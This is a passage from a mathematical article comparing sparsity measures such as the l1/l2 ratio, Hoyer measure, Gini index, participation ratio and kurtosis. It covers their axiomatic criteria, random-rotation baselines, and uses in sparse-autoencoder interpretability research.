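| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1.73 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
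| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

By this ratio, (10, 1, 1, 1) is sparser than (1, 1, 0, 0), even though the first vector has no zeros and the second is half zeros. SAS's *Hoyer's sparseness measure* gives a similar example with six nonzero entries, (0.9948, 0.08, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02), which has a Hoyer measure of 0.87. A vector with one entry of 10 and 999 entries of 0.01 has a Hoyer measure of 0.97.

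r, r², r²/n, S and the Hoyer measure all rank vectors of the same length in the same order of sparsity, because each can be computed from any of the others. Their values aren't interchangeable, so a reported figure is hard to use without its formula. For example, S and the Hoyer measure both run from 0 to 1 and are both called sparseness, but on (1, 1, 0, 0) S is 0.67 and the Hoyer measure is 0.59.

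### Different vectors with the same ratio

The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 1) have the same ratio, r = √2. The first has an l1 norm of 2 and an l2 norm of √2, and the second has an l1 norm of 6 and an l2 norm of √18 = 3√2. Both therefore have an effective number of active entries of 2 and a Hoyer measure of 0.43.

Most people would not call these vectors equally sparse. The first has two equal entries and a zero. The second has no zeros, but one entry holds 89 percent of the energy. Keeping only the largest entry would lose half of the energy in the first vector and 11 percent in the second. Skipping zeros would remove one entry from the first vector and none from the second.

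(1, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 1) tie because r is, up to a factor of √n, the cosine of the angle between the vector of absolute values and the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Both lie about 35 degrees from (1, 1, 1), in different directions. Describing the relative sizes of three entries takes two numbers, and r is only one number. Describing n entries takes n − 1 numbers, so r leaves out more information as n grows.

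We can work out how much r leaves open about the largest entry. Let p be the largest entry's share of the l1 norm. The squared shares add up to 1/r². This sum is at least p², since p² is one of its terms, and at most p, since replacing one factor in each square by p can't make it smaller. Therefore

1/r² ≤ p ≤ 1/r.

If r² = 4, the largest entry makes up between 25 and 50 percent of the l1 norm. In a vector of 1000 entries, four equal entries and 996 zeros give 25 percent. One entry of 10 and 999 entries of 0.01 give about 50 percent, and r² is very close to 4. The two vectors differ much more in energy, the sum of squared entries, since the largest entry holds 25 percent of it in the first and 99.9 percent in the second. It therefore helps to report the largest entry's share of the energy alongside r².

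The ratio also doesn't depend on which entries are large, so averaging r² over many tokens can't show whether the same neuron dominates on every token, as A does in the five-neuron grid. Each row there has r² = 12²/104, or about 1.4.

### Use as a training penalty

Since r has a useful gradient, it can serve as a penalty during training as well as a measurement afterwards. Its derivative with respect to the size of one nonzero entry is

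(1/‖x‖₂) · (1 − |xᵢ| · ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂²).

This derivative is positive for entries smaller than ‖x‖₂²/‖x‖₁ and negative for larger ones. Minimising r therefore shrinks small entries and enlarges large ones, whereas minimising the l1 norm shrinks them all at the same rate. For (4, 1, 1), the threshold is 18/6 = 3, so the 4 grows and the 1s shrink. For (1, 1, 0), the threshold is 1, which equals the two active entries, so the penalty doesn't change them until something else makes them unequal.

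Two papers from 2026 use the ratio in this way, one down the columns of the activation grid and the other along its rows. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) applies it to each latent across samples. In the simplest design, a latent is the product of two dot products with the activation vector, which makes it a quadratic function of the input. More complex latents add several such products. The autoencoder reconstructs all products xᵢxⱼ of the vector's entries instead of the vector itself. The aim is to capture concepts that occupy a curved or multi-dimensional region of activation space and that an ordinary SAE would split among many directions.

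Their penalty is the Hoyer density, (r − 1)/(√n − 1), which is 1 minus the Hoyer measure. Here n is the number of tokens in a training batch, which is 8,192 (32 texts of 256 tokens each). A latent that takes the same nonzero value on 1 percent of the tokens and zero on the rest has a density of 0.09, and one that does so on half the tokens has a density of 0.70. Before computing r, the method subtracts a learned offset from each latent, which deals with the resting-rate problem that Rolls and Tovee encountered in neurons. A latent that equals 5 on most tokens and differs on a few then counts as sparse.

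The training loss is the reconstruction error plus 0.3 times the average density. Dooms and colleagues chose the ratio because penalising an ordinary norm causes shrinkage and can produce dead latents, which never activate. They trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. On most layers, these autoencoders reconstructed the table of products better than a standard SAE that keeps 32 active latents per token. The whole architecture differs between the two, so the comparison is weak evidence about the penalty. Even with the penalty, about 10 percent of the latents are dense in the autoencoder they published for browsing.

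A better test of the penalty's influence is to vary its weight between 0 and 1, as Dooms and colleagues did. When they paired up the latents of two of the resulting autoencoders as well as possible, the latents agreed only 15 to 50 percent. The spaces spanned by all the latents agreed above 90 percent for similar levels of sparsity. The penalty's weight therefore strongly affects the individual latents that a researcher would try to interpret, with little effect on which part of the activation space the autoencoder captures.

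*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) computes the ratio across latents for each input. It starts from the Top-k SAE, which keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for an l1 penalty, but nothing in the training then concentrates the activations any further. The paper therefore adds λ times the average of r to the training loss, computing r from the activations before the selection step. The average covers only latents that the selection step keeps for at least one input in the batch. Other latents get no signal from the reconstruction error, so a penalty could only push them towards zero.

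The experiments used image representations from three vision models, two image datasets, and k = 32, 64 and 128, giving 18 combinations. Each SAE had 8,192 latents. Jacquier and colleagues measured interpretability mainly with a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. They also tested a second penalty, the l1 norm of the activations that the selection step discards. The table shows three of the combinations at k = 32.

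| Vision model and images | Measure | No penalty | l1/l2 ratio | l1 on discarded activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | Monosemanticity | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.526 |
| | Variance explained | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.774 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | Monosemanticity | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.594 |
| | Variance explained | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.774 |
| Supervised ViT, Open Images | Monosemanticity | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.290 |
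| | Variance explained | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.658 |

The ratio penalty improved reconstruction in all 18 combinations and mean monosemanticity in 16, though the monosemanticity gains were small for CLIP and SigLIP2. The restricted l1 penalty gave higher monosemanticity every time. Jacquier and colleagues chose λ to maximise mean monosemanticity on separate validation images, which favours both penalties over the baseline. But the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class also rose in nearly every case, and they did not use this measure to choose λ.

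The ratio penalty concentrated the activations better. With CLIP at k = 64, it made the largest activation much larger and the rest fall off faster, as expected from the derivative. To see whether information was concentrated too, Jacquier and colleagues kept only the few largest activations for each image and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ratio penalty gave higher accuracy when few activations were kept, for all three vision models and all three values of k. With enough activations, the CLIP classifiers all levelled off at about 82 percent, so the penalty had put the same information into fewer latents.

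The concentration comes with more dead latents. For SigLIP2 on Open Images at k = 64, their number rose from 140 to 254. Applying the penalty to all latents, including those that no input in the batch selects, produces far more. In the supervised ViT on Open Images at k = 32, it raised the number of dead latents from 9 to 2,052, a quarter of the total.

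## Other sparsity measures and the tests they pass

The l1/l2 ratio gives (1, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 1) the same effective number of active entries, 2, although the 4 holds 89 percent of the second vector's energy. Two other common measures, the participation ratio and the entropy of the energy shares, give the two vectors different values. Researchers also use kurtosis and the Gini index.

### Effective numbers from energy shares

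Write eᵢ = xᵢ² / (x₁² + … + xₙ²) for coordinate i's share of the energy. The participation ratio is

PR = 1 / Σeᵢ² = (Σxᵢ²)² / Σxᵢ⁴.

Like r², the participation ratio equals k when k entries have the same size and the rest are zero. It is r² computed on the squared entries. Squaring gives large entries more weight, so the participation ratio of (4, 1, 1) is 18²/258, or about 1.26.

The entropy of the energy shares is

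H = −Σ eᵢ ln eᵢ, counting 0 ln 0 as 0.

The entropy H is 0 when one coordinate holds all the energy and ln n when all coordinates hold equal amounts. Its exponential, e^H, is an effective number of coordinates between 1 and n. Lopes notes that Coifman and Wickerhauser used this number to measure effective dimension in early work on wavelets.

Both belong to one family, which also contains r²:

N_q = (Σ eᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

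This is the formula Lopes uses, applied to shares of the energy instead of shares of the l1 norm. At q = ½, each term is |xᵢ| / ‖x‖₂ and the exponent is 2, so the sum is r and the result is r². The limit at q = 1 is e^H, and q = 2 gives the participation ratio. Ecologists call these Hill numbers, and their logarithms are the Rényi entropies. *A survey of uncertainty principles and some signal processing applications* (2012) points out that if the l2 norm is fixed, minimising the l1 norm is the same as minimising the Rényi entropy of order ½.

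| Order q | Measure | (1, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 1) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/100 | One 10 and 999 entries of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | number of nonzero entries | 2 | 3 | 100 | 1000 |
| ½ | r² | 2 | 2 | 16 | 3.99 |
| 1 | e^H | 2 | 1.53 | 4.8 | 1.01 |
| 2 | participation ratio | 2 | 1.26 | 2.5 | 1.002 |
| ∞ | 1 / largest energy share | 2 | 1.13 | 1.6 | 1.001 |

The values never rise as q increases, so the participation ratio is at most e^H, which is at most r². The three are equal when all the nonzero entries have the same size, and they differ most when the vector has a long tail.

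Which of two vectors is sparser can also depend on the order. A vector with three equal entries and 997 zeros has an effective number of 3 at every order. It is sparser than the vector in the last column by r² (3 against 3.99), but much less sparse by the participation ratio (3 against 1.002). A claim that one layer is sparser than another may therefore depend on the measure.

It also matters whether the shares are of energy or of size. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Effective Number of Nonzeros*, use the entropy of the shares pᵢ = |xᵢ| / ‖x‖₁ and show that the resulting effective number is

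2^(entropy in bits) = l0 · 2^(−D),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the shares of the nonzero entries are from being equal. The formula starts from the zero count and discounts it for inequality.

He and colleagues argue that a tail of tiny entries hardly affects this number, even in high dimensions, but this is true only if the tail's share of the l1 norm is small enough. For a vector with one large entry and 999 equal small ones, the effective number is 2.8 if the small entries make up 10 percent of the l1 norm, and 63 if they make up half, as in the last column of the table. In the second case, the small entries hold only 0.1 percent of the energy, so e^H, computed from energy shares, is 1.01.

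### Kurtosis

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. If m is the mean of the entries,

K = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)⁴ / ((1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)²)².

Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and 6 for a Laplace distribution. Some software subtracts 3, so a Gaussian scores 0. Researchers also use it to test whether a basis is privileged.

Leaving out the subtraction of m gives the uncentred kurtosis, which is n divided by the participation ratio:

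n Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)² = n / PR.

A long vector of Gaussian numbers with mean zero therefore has a participation ratio of about n/3.

The two versions are nearly the same when the entries average close to zero, but ReLU outputs can't be negative, so their average can be well above zero. If 1 percent of the entries are 1 and the rest are 0, the centred kurtosis is 98 and the uncentred kurtosis is 100. If 99 percent are 1 and the rest are 0, the centred kurtosis is still 98, because the few zeros are now the outliers, but the uncentred kurtosis drops to 1.01. So a high centred kurtosis doesn't by itself show that most neurons are inactive.

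### The Gini index

The Gini index comes from the study of wealth, with the sizes of the entries in place of people's fortunes. Sort the sizes so that c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ. Hurley and Rickard write the index as

G = 1 − 2 Σ (cₖ / ‖x‖₁) · (n − k + ½) / n.

An equivalent formula adds up the differences between all pairs of entries:

G = (Σ |cᵢ − cⱼ|) / (n‖x‖₁), where the sum runs over all pairs i < j.

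The Gini index is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 − 1/n when only one of the n entries is nonzero. Suppose we add up the entries' sizes from smallest to largest and plot the fraction of the total reached against the fraction of entries counted. The Gini index is twice the area between this curve and the diagonal.

For a vector with k equal nonzero entries and n − k zeros, the Gini index G is 1 − k/n, so n(1 − G) is another effective number, though not a Hill number. It is very sensitive to tails of small entries. A vector with one entry of 10 and 999 of 0.01 has a G of 0.499 and an effective number of 501. A vector with 500 equal nonzero entries and 500 zeros has almost the same G, 0.5. This is strange under the working idea of sparsity as concentrated energy, since one entry of the first vector holds 99.9 percent of the energy.

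Hurley and Rickard deliberately give small coefficients larger weights than large ones, so that a few large coefficients don't dominate the index. Computing the index on the squared entries instead gives G = 0.998 and an effective number of 2. The Gini index of the sizes also fails to distinguish (1, 1, 0) from (4, 1, 1), since both have G = 1/3.

### Six criteria

Hurley and Rickard propose six criteria for choosing among such measures. The economist Hugh Dalton used the first four in 1920 for measures of income inequality. All six apply to the absolute values of the entries.

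- **Robin Hood:** moving some size from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
- **Scaling:** multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves sparsity unchanged.
- **Rising Tide:** adding the same positive amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless all entries were already equal.
- **Cloning:** joining a vector to an exact copy of itself leaves sparsity unchanged.
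- **Bill Gates:** once an entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity.
- **Babies:** adding an entry of zero raises sparsity.

The next table gives the Hoyer measure and the Gini index for Hurley and Rickard's small vectors before and after the change each criterion describes. The starting vector is (0, 1, 3, 5) for every criterion except Rising Tide. The preprint omits two entries from the cloned vector, so the table uses the full clone.

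| Criterion | Vector after the change | Sparsity should | Hoyer measure | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | (0, 2, 3, 4) | fall | 0.48 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.36 |
| Scaling | (0, 2, 6, 10) | stay the same | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| Rising Tide | (1, 3, 5) → (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) | fall | 0.29 → 0.22 | 0.30 → 0.25 |
| Cloning | (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) | stay the same | 0.48 → 0.37 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
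| Bill Gates | (0, 1, 3, 20) | rise | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Babies | (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | rise | 0.48 → 0.64 | 0.47 → 0.65 |

Because the criteria depend only on magnitudes, Rising Tide doesn't describe what happens when a bias shifts a neuron's output. For example, adding 1 to both entries of (−1, 1) gives (0, 2), which is sparser.

Hurley and Rickard test fifteen measures in all. They orient most of them so that a higher value means a sparser vector, which is why they count zeros instead of nonzero entries, put a minus sign in front of the l1 norm and use l2/l1, which is 1/r. Their fourth-power measure is κ4 = Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)². These are the preprint's verdicts on six of the fifteen:

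| Criterion | Number of zeros | −l1 | l2/l1 | κ4 | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Scaling | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Rising Tide | fail | pass | fail (an error) | pass | pass | pass |
| Cloning | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Bill Gates | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Babies | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

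The Gini index is the only one of the fifteen measures that passes every test, so Hurley and Rickard recommend it. The Hoyer measure fails only the Cloning test.

### The error in the Rising Tide row

The preprint's conclusion that l2/l1 fails Rising Tide can't be right. For a fixed n, both l2/l1 and the Hoyer measure increase as r decreases. Rising Tide doesn't change n, so either both measures pass or both fail. In the preprint's own example, l2/l1 falls from 0.657 for (1, 3, 5) to 0.637 for (1.5, 3.5, 5.5), as Rising Tide requires.

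We can find the mistake by redoing the algebra. Let s₁ be the sum of the entries and s₂ the sum of their squares, and add a > 0 to every entry. The criterion requires

√(s₂ + 2as₁ + na²) / (s₁ + na) < √s₂ / s₁.

Squaring both sides, multiplying out and cancelling the common term s₁²s₂ leaves

a (n s₂ − s₁²)(2s₁ + na) > 0.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, n s₂ is greater than s₁² unless all the entries are equal, which the criterion excludes, so l2/l1 always passes. Hurley and Rickard misplace the factor n when they rearrange the inequality and get a condition that no positive a can meet. Their proof that the Hoyer measure passes uses the correct inequality, n s₂ > s₁².

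Any measure that passes Robin Hood and Scaling must also pass Rising Tide, which is another way to see that something is wrong. Adding a constant to every entry and then rescaling to the original total moves each entry the same fraction of the way towards the mean, and a series of Robin Hood transfers can do the same. For example, adding 0.5 to each entry of (1, 3, 5) gives (1.5, 3.5, 5.5), and multiplying that by 6/7 gives about (1.29, 3, 4.71). Moving 0.29 from the largest entry of (1, 3, 5) to the smallest gives the same result.

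Two other criteria are redundant too. Hurley and Rickard prove that Bill Gates follows from Robin Hood and Scaling, and that Babies follows from Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning. A measure that passes those three therefore passes all six.

The journal version of the paper, published in 2009, reaches a different overall result. In it, Hurley and Rickard name two measures that pass all six criteria, the Gini index and the pq-mean with p ≤ 1 and q > 1. Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015), in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, write the pq-mean as

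−n^(1/q − 1/p) · ‖x‖ₚ / ‖x‖_q, where ‖x‖ₚ = (Σ|xᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 and q = 2, this is −r/√n. At a fixed n, it rises and falls with l2/l1, so the journal result implies that l2/l1 passes Rising Tide. The result also implies that r²/n, the index that Treves and Rolls introduced for patterns of neural firing, passes all six criteria once its sign is reversed. The ratio of norms can therefore pass all six if the Hoyer measure's correction for n is replaced with a different one.

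### Later measures that pass

In *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) add 1 to the pq-mean and call the result the PQ Index. With p = 1 and q = 2, it is 1 − r/√n. They wanted to know how many weights they could remove from a trained network, so they needed a measure they could compare across networks of different sizes as pruning went on. The factor 1/√n makes this possible. Joining a vector to a copy of itself multiplies both r and √n by √2, so the index stays the same.

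The index also gives them a rule for how much to prune. If the total size of the weights they remove is at most η times that of the weights they keep, then with p = 1 and q = 2 they must keep at least r²/(1 + η)² weights. Setting η to 0, which worked safely in their experiments, reduces this bound to r². They note that the Gini index provides no such rule.

Pastor and colleagues treat sparsity and entropy together, starting from five axioms: continuity, indifference to the order of the entries, and equivalents of Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning. Equivalents of the other three criteria follow from these axioms. They also correct several of Hurley and Rickard's proofs. In their table, the Gini index fails Cloning because they define it with a factor of 1/(n + 1) where Hurley and Rickard use 1/n. Their formula gives 0.38 for (0, 1, 3, 5) and 0.42 for its clone, while Hurley and Rickard's gives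 0.47 for both. The formula therefore needs to be reported along with a Gini index, as it does with a Hoyer measure.

The criteria rule out some bad measures but leave infinitely many to choose from. In *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity*, Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues (2016) construct a family of measures from the differences between entries, prove that every member meets the criteria and show that the Gini index is the first-order case. When they used the family to reconstruct compressed signals, the best order depended on the type of data, its sparsity and the degree of compression. *Constructing Measures of Sparsity* (2020) starts with a definition broad enough to generate the various measures that are useful in practice.

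### Transfers of size and transfers of energy

κ4 is the reciprocal of the participation ratio, and so it is the uncentred kurtosis without its factor of n. This missing factor explains two of its three failures. Cloning a vector doubles the sum of fourth powers and quadruples the square of the energy, which halves κ4. Multiplying by n cancels the change. Adding a zero leaves κ4 as it was, but n κ4 rises, as Babies requires. Pastor and colleagues include the factor in their definition of kurtosis.

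Uncentred kurtosis still fails the Robin Hood test. Hurley and Rickard's counterexample moves 0.01 from the middle entry of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest, giving (0.31, 0.99, 2). The kurtosis should fall, but it rises from 1.969 to 1.976. The transfer keeps the total size the same but lowers the total energy from 5.09 to 5.076, so the untouched entry of 2 holds a slightly larger share of the energy, 78.8 percent instead of 78.6 percent. The fourth powers magnify this increase.

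Whether this counts against kurtosis depends on what the Robin Hood transfer should move. Hurley and Rickard describe sparsity as a concentration of energy, and treat wealth as interchangeable with energy when they explain the criteria, but the transfer in their formulas moves size. If it moves energy instead, the denominator of κ4 stays fixed and Σxᵢ⁴, the sum of the squared energies, always falls. The uncentred kurtosis then passes Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning, and hence all six criteria, as long as we read "entry" as "energy of an entry" throughout.

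The Gini index of the sizes has the opposite problem. In a vector with entries 3 and 2 and ten entries of 1, moving one unit of energy from the 3 to the 2 changes their energies from 9 and 4 to 8 and 5, so the entries become √8 and √5. The energy is now more evenly spread, yet the Gini index rises from 0.1722 to 0.1728. This happens because the total size of the two large entries increases slightly, which leaves the ten small ones with a smaller share.

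The l1/l2 ratio, r, passes both versions of the test. A transfer of size keeps the l1 norm fixed and lowers the l2 norm, while a transfer of energy keeps the l2 norm fixed and raises the l1 norm, so both increase r. r² is the Hill number of order ½ of the energy shares, and every higher order fails the size version for some vectors. For example, the entropy, at order 1, fails by a tiny margin on (0.3, 1, 2).

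The preprint marks the entropy of energy shares as failing all six criteria. But rescaling a vector doesn't change its energy shares, so the entropy must pass Scaling. Hurley and Rickard also didn't reverse its sign, so higher values mean a less sparse vector, which makes the measure fail Robin Hood.

A practical weakness of κ4 is that it changes little until a vector is already very sparse. For a vector of k ones and n − k zeros, κ4 is 1/k. With 1000 entries, cutting the ones from 1000 to 100 raises κ4 only from 0.001 to 0.01, while cutting them from 10 to 1 raises it from 0.1 to 1. Hurley and Rickard saw this late increase in simulations and worried that κ4 would give an optimiser little guidance. Taking the logarithm of κ4, or using the participation ratio itself, would avoid the problem.

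### Whether Cloning is desirable

Hurley and Rickard call Cloning somewhat controversial, at least for certain applications. They defend it by arguing that as one draws more numbers from the same distribution, their measured sparsity should approach a fixed value. This makes sense for comparing the shapes of distributions, such as when testing whether the activations in a wide layer have heavier tails than those in a narrow one.

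For someone who wants to explain an activation vector neuron by neuron, the number of active neurons matters more than the proportion. In T5-Base, about 92 of the 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer are active on an average token. A layer four times as wide with the same proportion active would have about 369 active neurons. A measure that passes Cloning would give both layers the same score, although explaining the wider layer's activations on a token would take four times as much work.

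Pastor and colleagues draw the same distinction between relative and absolute measures. In their example, (1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) are equally sparse in the relative sense, because describing either exactly takes half of its entries. They differ in the absolute sense, because the first takes one entry and the second takes two. The effective numbers r², e^H and the participation ratio are absolute, so they double when a vector is joined to a copy of itself. Dividing them by n makes them relative.

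The Babies test raises a similar difficulty, because a dead neuron adds a zero to every activation vector. Adding a thousand dead neurons to a layer would make it sparser according to the Gini index, the Hoyer measure or r²/n, but no easier to interpret. It would leave r² and the participation ratio unchanged, so they fail the test, even though staying unchanged is the better behaviour here.

The Hoyer measure's own failure on Cloning matters less than the small example suggests. Pastor and colleagues show that joining m copies of a vector multiplies its Hoyer measure by

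(√n − 1) / (√n − 1/√m).

For m = 2, this factor is 0.77 when n = 4 but 0.995 when n = 4,096. For layers of realistic width, the Hoyer measure is therefore almost purely a measure of relative rather than absolute sparsity, like the Gini index.

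## How the measures behave as dimension grows

The ratio r lies between 1 and √n, so its maximum grows with layer width. It can reach 27.7 in a layer with 768 coordinates and 64 in one with 4,096. Concatenating a vector with a copy of itself multiplies r by √2, even though the relative sizes of the entries stay the same.

This means raw ratios from layers of different widths can't be compared directly. Suppose r is 22.1 in both of these layers, so r² is about 489. That is 64 percent of the coordinates in the narrow layer, which is what random numbers would give, but only 12 percent in the wide one. To interpret r, we need to know its value for a vector with the same number of coordinates and no structure.

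### The value for a random direction

We can pick a direction uniformly at random by drawing n independent numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution and taking the direction of the vector g = (g₁, …, gₙ). The joint density depends only on the length of g, so every direction is equally likely, and the direction is independent of the length.

The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) works out the average size of one such number:

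E|gᵢ| = √(2/π) · ∫₀^∞ t e^(−t²/2) dt = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798.

The l1 norm therefore averages n√(2/π). The energy averages n, so the l2 norm of a long vector is close to √n. Dividing the first by the second gives

r ≈ √(2n/π) ≈ 0.80√n.

The exact mean takes one more step. Since r depends only on the direction of g, it is independent of the length, so E‖g‖₁ = E[r] · E‖g‖₂. The mean length of a Gaussian vector is √2 Γ((n+1)/2) / Γ(n/2), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. Hence

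E[r] = n Γ(n/2) / (√π Γ((n+1)/2)).

| n | Largest possible r | Mean r for a random direction | Standard deviation of r | Hoyer measure at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.70 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 768 | 27.7 | 22.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 51.07 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

These values also apply to any activation vector after a random rotation, because the rotation is equally likely to point the vector in any direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector with one active entry has r = 1 and a vector with 4,096 equal entries has r = 64, but after a random rotation both have an expected r of 51.07. Gravin and Jia (2026) use this property of random rotations in *L₁ versus L₂ Clustering* to study how the choice of axes affects methods that group data points by distance.

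A sparsity measure's random-rotation baseline is the value it takes after such a rotation. For a single vector and a measure that ignores scale, the Gaussian calculation gives this baseline, so no rotation is needed. In wide layers, the baseline is about 0.64n for r², n/3 for the participation ratio, 3 for kurtosis and 0.41 for the Gini index.

As dimension grows, the Hoyer measure's baseline for Gaussian noise falls towards 1 − √(2/π), or about 0.20. It doesn't approach 0 because a Hoyer measure of 0 requires all entries to have the same magnitude. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026), for example, applies the measure to a language model's last hidden state and correctly explains that 0 indicates a dense, uniform vector. But a dense vector of Gaussian noise would have a Hoyer measure of about 0.2, so a reported value of 0.25 is only about 0.05 above the noise baseline.

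Many studies average the Hoyer measure. *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)* (2026) computes it for each token and averages over tokens and a group of layers. Averaging does not change the baseline, but a few unusual tokens can shift the result. If one token in a hundred has a massive activation and a Hoyer measure near 1, and the others are at the baseline for n = 4,096, the average rises from 0.205 to 0.213. The increase is small, but it is more than twice the standard deviation of the measure for a single random vector.

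### Small departures from the baseline

The mean of r grows like √n, but its standard deviation hardly changes. We can see why by expanding the square of the l1 norm, as in the proof that r is at least 1. For a random direction,

r² = 1 + Σ |gᵢ||gⱼ| / ‖g‖₂², where the sum runs over all i ≠ j.

There are n(n − 1) terms in the sum, and each has mean (2/π)/n. The mean of r² is therefore 1 + 2(n − 1)/π. For large n, the square of the mean of r is close to 2n/π + 1/π. Subtracting the second from the first cancels everything that grows with n:

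variance of r ≈ 1 − 3/π ≈ 0.045,

so the standard deviation is about 0.21 at every large n.

Statisticians have long used this result to test whether data are Gaussian. The test divides the mean absolute deviation of the data by their standard deviation, which equals r/√n computed after subtracting the mean. R. C. Geary proposed it in 1935 and cites that work in his survey *Tests de la normalité* (1956). McCauley (1994), in *Goodness of Fit Tests*, gives the Gaussian mean of the ratio as 0.7979 and its standard deviation as 0.2123/√n, so r has mean 0.7979√n and standard deviation 0.2123. Komsta, in *Package {moments}*, calls the ratio "Geary's kurtosis", which can be confusing because the ratio falls as the tails get heavier, while ordinary kurtosis rises.

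McCauley's example also shows that r can exceed the baseline. For 584 measurements the ratio was 0.8823, so r was 21.3, more than nine standard deviations above the baseline of 19.3. The measurements were more even in size than Gaussian noise, with a kurtosis of only 1.91.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives the wrong variance for the l1 norm of a random unit vector. The paper uses this norm to show that a common method for bounding a network's outputs gives bounds that are far too wide. Its mean agrees with the one above, but it gives the variance as about 1 + 1/π, which would make the standard deviation 1.15. The paper's argument still holds because it only needs the variance to stay bounded as n grows. But using 1.15 as a baseline for r would hide departures that are easy to detect.

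Very low values of r almost never arise by chance in a wide layer. Gravin and Jia show that a randomly rotated vector has r ≤ √n/t with probability at most (e/t)ⁿ, for any t ≥ 1. With n = 4,096 and t = 4, the probability that r is 16 or less is at most 10⁻⁶⁸⁷. If the same random rotation is applied to a million activation vectors, the probability that any of them ends up that sparse is still at most 10⁻⁶⁸¹.

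They also prove that when one random rotation acts on many vectors, a weighted sum of the l1 norms stays close to its expected value, however many vectors there are. A single rotation is therefore enough to estimate the baseline for the average r of a wide layer. *Finding a sparse vector in a subspace* (2014) has a stronger result for random subspaces. If the subspace has a small enough dimension compared with n, every vector in it, even the sparsest, has an l1 norm close to the Gaussian value. So if a layer's activations occupy only a low-dimensional subspace, none of them will look sparse after a random rotation.

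All these results assume that the rotation is random and that nobody chose the vectors after seeing it. We cannot use them to predict r when someone searches for the rotation that makes the activations sparsest.

A departure from the baseline can be easy to detect and still be small. If r is 50 in a layer of 4,096 coordinates, it is five standard deviations below the baseline, so chance is a poor explanation. But the effective number of active entries has only fallen from about 2,608 to 2,500, and the Hoyer measure has only risen from 0.205 to 0.222. Describing a few neurons would not explain such a vector. In a layer of 16 coordinates, a drop of five standard deviations would lower r from 3.24 to 2.24 and roughly halve the effective number, from 10.5 to 5. r² is therefore a better guide to the size of a departure than the number of standard deviations, which indicates only whether the vector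 differs from noise.

### A fixed number or a fixed fraction

For k equal entries and n − k zeros, r is √k, so

Hoyer measure = (√n − √k) / (√n − 1).

If k stays fixed while n grows, this tends to 1. If k is a fixed fraction f of n, it tends to 1 − √f. The second limit is an instance of a general rule. *Quick and Consistent Sparsity Estimation for Streaming Images with Noise* (2023) shows that for large images the Hoyer measure approaches

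1 − (mean size of the entries) / (root mean square of the entries).

If a fraction f of the entries are 1 and the rest are 0, the mean is f and the root mean square is √f. The same rule gives the baseline of 0.20 for Gaussian entries.

| n | Hoyer measure, 32 active entries | r² | Hoyer measure, 10% of entries active | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.83 | 32 | 0.71 | 77 |
| 4,096 | 0.93 | 32 | 0.69 | 410 |
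| 65,536 | 0.98 | 32 | 0.69 | 6,554 |

The Hoyer measure rises in the left half of the table, although the number of active entries is constant, and barely changes in the right half, where that number grows 85-fold. Hoyer used the measure on data of a fixed size, where this doesn't matter.

Dimension matters a great deal when researchers compare an MLP layer with an SAE, which is usually much wider. Suppose an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons with 92 active on a token, as in T5-Base, and an SAE with 131,072 latents describes the same token with 1,000 active latents. If, for simplicity, the active units in each are equal in size, the Hoyer measure is 0.84 for the MLP layer and 0.92 for the SAE. The SAE looks sparser, although someone explaining the token would have to read more than ten times as many latents as neurons. The Gini index has the same problem, at 0.970 for the MLP layer and 0.992 for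 the SAE. The effective number r² is 92 for the MLP layer and 1,000 for the SAE.

The fraction is still the right quantity for some questions, such as how selective a typical latent is. Only 0.8 percent of the latents are active on a token, compared with 3 percent of the neurons. A reader who has r² and n can work out both the count and the fraction, but can work out neither from a Hoyer measure without n.

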